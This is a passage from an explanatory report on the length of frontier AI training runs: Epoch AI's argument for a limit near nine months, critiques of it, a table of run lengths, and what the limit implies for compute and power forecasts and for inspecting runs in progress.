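NickGabs therefore emailed developers to ask. Many did not reply, and many who did said they could not disclose the information. The most useful answers came from people on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models. They wrote that researchers don't plan around future hardware and software the way the model implies, because progress is too hard to predict. According to them, OpenAI changed the hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. They also said that researchers may switch to unexpected new methods midway, which can lengthen a run too.

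Sevilla and colleagues expected nearly the opposite from unpredictable progress. Borrowing from portfolio theory, they argued that developers who are unsure about the future should avoid committing money to long projects, which favours shorter runs. Both could be right, because uncertainty may make developers plan shorter runs and surprises may then make those runs last longer than planned. However, the account of GPT-4 is second-hand, and EleutherAI's members know more about their own runs than about OpenAI's.

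After about 50 hours of work, NickGabs was more than 95% confident that the model does not accurately describe how researchers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that this would remain true. The statistical tests alone don't justify that much confidence, but the old chips, the many very short runs and the replies from EleutherAI also support the conclusion. NickGabs still found Epoch's limits plausible and suggested a rough limit of six months for runs before 2030, based on the longest run in the data. An extrapolation from the longest run of each year gave 6.6 months in 2030, but later years had many more records, which alone makes a very long run more likely to appear.

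### Epoch's later reply

After Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, someone at Epoch wrote a reply, printed with the post, that largely conceded the point about how developers decide. The writer thought developers mainly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying its release. Newer data also suggested that runs were getting longer and might reach nine months by the end of the decade. But the writer still found the original argument convincing as an upper bound, and expected a limit of about a year to be "roughly binding" as long as hardware and software kept improving at the same pace.

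Epoch can consistently hold both views. If an AI system is still improving after ten months, its developer may continue training because the gains seem worth the delay. The run would be wasteful as Epoch's model defines it, but continuing would not necessarily be a mistake, since the developer can no longer choose to start later. The developer must then decide whether to continue or begin again, which depends on how much of the new technology it can use in the existing run.

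"Binding" is a stronger claim than "wasteful", however, because it implies that developers will stop near the limit. Short runs can't confirm this, because a developer who worries about losing customers to a rival would stop after three months whether or not Epoch's argument is correct. The two explanations give different predictions only when runs approach a year and models are still improving. The risk of losing customers might then not be enough to stop a developer, but Epoch's argument implies that a competitor who started later will soon release something better.

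## How long do frontier runs last, and how do forecasts use the limit?

Falcon-180B had the longest training run of any language model in Epoch AI's table of training times, at 180 days, or about half a year. The longest run of any kind in the table was for OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, at 296 days. The table below includes the best-known large language models.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length (days) |
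|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
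| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

The six runs that used more than 10^25 FLOP all took between 89 and 104 days. Run lengths rose quickly from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the largest runs then stopped getting longer, at least until early 2025. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 and trained for five fewer days (own calculation).

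The longest language-model runs came from developers with much less computing power. EXAONE 4.0 trained for about six weeks longer than Grok 3 but used less than 1% as much compute. On average, Grok 3's cluster ran nearly 200 times as fast as the clusters used for EXAONE 4.0 and Falcon-180B (own calculation). A developer with few chips needs more time to train a large model, so a long run often indicates a small cluster.

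Some of these lengths are uncertain. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI gave 72 days for Llama 3.1 405B instead of 89, and described GPT-4's roughly 100 days as speculation.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

The newest entry in the table is from July 2025. The table doesn't give a training length for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers rarely publish how long their training runs last, even when they let anyone download their models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two releases met the criterion for development time, and only two met the criterion for final training compute. Some developers reported GPU-hours or a compute budget without explaining the method or which stages the number covered. The audit left out closed models, whose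 developers are unlikely to disclose more.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a run's length from other details. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that uses 35 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text. Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so pre-training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip sustained 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, pre-training took about 18 days, or about five weeks at half that speed (own calculation).

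That estimate covers only the first stage. Microsoft then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, to produce three specialist models, and then combined them into one. The token counts aren't enough to work out how long these later stages took, and it isn't obvious whether the run ended before the specialists were trained, after they were trained or after they were combined.

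*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, is unusual in giving a time for each stage:

| Stage | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 23 days | 235,000 |
| Long-context training | 20 hours | 2,000 |
| Mid-training | 7 days | 12,000 |
| Post-training | 10 days | 4,000 |

If the stages ran one after another, the whole process took about 41 days, nearly twice as long as pre-training alone. But pre-training used 93% of the GPU-hours and post-training less than 2% (own calculation). This matters for Epoch's argument because a developer who uses only a few chips for ten days loses very little by not waiting for better ones, although those ten days delay the release just as much as ten days of pre-training would.

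Post-training can take longer at the frontier. In May 2026 Elon Musk said that xAI had finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter base model and moved on to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a Chinese news report of 18 July, people regard that model as the basis of Grok 4.5, which was already in use by then. The later stages therefore ended within about two and a half months of Musk's announcement. If they took most of that time, counting them would nearly double the length of a run like Grok 3's.

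### The projected crossover in 2027

In July 2025 Emberson and Edelman estimated when frontier runs would reach the limit. They used the 38 language models published since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when published and had an estimated training time. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027.

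Epoch AI estimated an interval for the date by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly refitting the trend to random resamples of the models. It paired each refitted trend with a randomly drawn limit and calculated when the trend would reach that limit. The middle 90% of those dates ran from August 2025 to September 2029.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the limit. If runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, a limit of 6.1 months, the low end of its interval, moves the crossover to about May 2026, and a limit of 14.2 months moves it to late 2028. Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress a year gives a limit of 4.6 months, which the trend line crossed in mid-2025 (own calculation).

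The trend line also gives longer training times than the largest models have had. If it reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, it would have been at about four months when Grok 3 came out, and would be above seven months for a typical frontier model released in December 2026 (own calculation). Grok 3 trained for three months. If run length grew 1.4x a year from there, it would reach the limit in spring 2028. If the largest runs have stayed at around 95 days, as they did from 2023 to early 2025, they aren't approaching the limit.

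Developers would also gain little from extending runs towards the limit. In the basic model, a developer who trains for 8.6 months instead of 90 days, with the same budget and finishing date, gets about 50% more effective compute. Frontier training compute grows by that much in three months (own calculation).

### What would happen if runs stopped getting longer?

If runs lengthened by 1.4x a year while frontier training compute grew 5x a year, the remaining 3.6x must have come from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. Longer runs then account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If runs stopped lengthening and the other factors kept growing at the same rate, compute would grow 3.6x a year. A tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17, and after three years the largest run would use a little over a third of the compute it would have used on the old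 trend (own calculation).

Emberson and Edelman gave a larger share, about a third of the growth since 2018. Their figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis of frontier models since that year, which found that chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips per run 1.69x and training time 1.53x. The logarithm of 1.53 is about a third of the sum of the three logarithms. The share since 2020 is smaller because training time grew more slowly, by 1.4x a year, while compute grew faster, by 5x a year against 4.2x in the analysis that starts in 2018. Both shares are reasonable for their periods, but the share since 2020 is the better guide to what developers would lose now.

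Developers have already increased training compute quickly without lengthening runs. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training compute grew about 4.3x a year while run length fell slightly (own calculation). Two models from different companies are weak evidence for a growth rate, but they suggest that compute can grow nearly as fast when runs stop getting longer, as long as developers can keep adding chips fast enough.

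Recent figures for chip supply are mixed:

- The computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026.
- The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. That is 3.3x a year (own calculation).
- OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

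Only OpenAI's growth exceeds 3.6x. A leading developer can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's overview *AI scaling*. But the record for a single site may rise more slowly from here. In May 2026, the largest site had computing power equivalent to 760,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million for the start of 2028, which implies growth of about 2.7x a year (own calculation). To scale up runs faster than that, developers would have to spread a run over several sites.

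Developers can also devote more of their existing chips to the largest run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports, based on stock-market filings, that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research compute on other work, such as experiments. This approach has a limit too. If a developer's stock of chips grows 2.5x a year and it wants training compute to grow 5x a year without longer runs, the largest run's share of the chips must double every year. A developer that starts with a tenth of its chips on that run would be using all of them in a little over three years (own calculation).

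In 2025 Epoch AI expected that labs could sustain 5x growth for another one to two years by reallocating chips. It expected growth to slow after that because larger clusters take longer to build, with each tenfold increase in scale adding about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Labs would therefore exhaust the gains from reallocation in 2026 or 2027, around the time that runs were projected to reach the nine-month limit. If both forecasts are right, developers will lose two ways of increasing compute, reallocating chips and lengthening runs, at nearly the same time.

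### Run length in forecasts of compute and power

With a longer run, a developer needs fewer chips, and therefore less electricity, at once. Run length is therefore important to the forecast in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), where Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch considered runs of two to nine months and thought runs of more than a year unlikely, for much the same reasons as in *The longest training run*.

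The power estimate starts with Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient by then, and a switch to less precise arithmetic to double efficiency. It also expected runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

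The threefold increase comes from extrapolating 20% annual growth in training time. Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, found that rate among notable models since 2010, a group that includes many small academic systems. Tripling Llama's run gives seven months if it lasted 72 days, or almost nine if it lasted 89. The forecast run would therefore take most or all of the 8.6 months that the later limit allows (own calculation).

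Without longer runs, the factor of 24 falls to eight and the power requirement rises to about 17 gigawatts (own calculation). Epoch AI thought local power supplies were unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts, so the developer would have to distribute the run across regions. Even then, Epoch AI's central estimate for the best-supplied American company was only 8 gigawatts, though its range for distributed power, 2 to 45 gigawatts, includes 17. With 8 gigawatts and no increase in run length, the largest run would reach about 10^29 FLOP, half the forecast (own calculation) but still far larger than any known run.

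One example in the same forecast exceeds the later limit of 8.6 months. Epoch AI estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus could support a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if training lasted more than 300 days. Stopping at 8.6 months would reduce that run's compute by at least an eighth (own calculation), which is small compared with the uncertainty about power.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the limit to cap run length. Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest run from investment, hardware price-performance and run length, then estimated how many other models would come close to that amount. Its median projection was more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. These counts matter to regulators because some laws apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act.

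The projected run length starts at 100 days, based on models such as GPT-4 and Grok 3. In the low case it stays there, because competition pushes developers to release models often. In the high case it grows by 31% a year at first and levels off after 2030 at about nine months. In the median case it initially grows by about 13% a year. Even at that pace, it would not reach nine months until about 2033 (own calculation).

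Epoch AI published this projection two months before Emberson and Edelman's, in which runs reach the limit in 2027. The two projections differ in their starting points as well as their growth rates. The earlier one started from the lengths of the largest recent runs, while Emberson and Edelman extended a line through all 38 models since 2020. Because the largest runs have been similar in length since GPT-4, the slower projection seems safer for forecasting the very largest models.

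The choice of run length barely affects the projected number of models above a compute threshold. When Epoch AI varied one input at a time, run length mattered little even compared with investment, and the results depended more on how many models developers release and how compute is spread among them. A nine-month run uses about 2.7 times the compute of a 100-day run on the same chips. If compute grows 4.6x a year, as in the median projection, that difference shifts when the largest run passes a threshold by about eight months. Investment in the largest cluster in 2030 ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion across the scenarios, a factor of 33 (own calculation).

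### Time to inspect a model in training

Run length also matters to people who want to examine a model before it is finished. A developer willing to pause a run can give its own safety researchers as much time as they need. Outside inspectors who visit data centres on a fixed schedule can't pause a run, and a short one may start and finish between two visits.

If inspectors come once a year and a run can start at any time, they have about a 25% chance of visiting during a 90-day run and a 72% chance during an 8.6-month run. They would have to come about every three months to be certain of seeing every 90-day run (own calculation). Inspectors who visit a run only once may miss a problem that develops late in training. Post-training is even harder to catch if inspectors look for heavy use of chips, because it may need only a small part of a developer's cluster, as with EngGPT2.

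Longer runs can also make oversight harder. A developer who spreads the same computation over 8.6 months instead of 90 days needs only about a third as many chips (own calculation), and a smaller cluster uses less power and attracts less attention. The limit on run length helps regulators because very long runs on a small cluster aren't worthwhile. At the average speed of the cluster that trained Falcon-180B, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 13 years (own calculation). Regulators could therefore look for runs of that size on much larger clusters, although they would also need to watch for developers who link many smaller ones.
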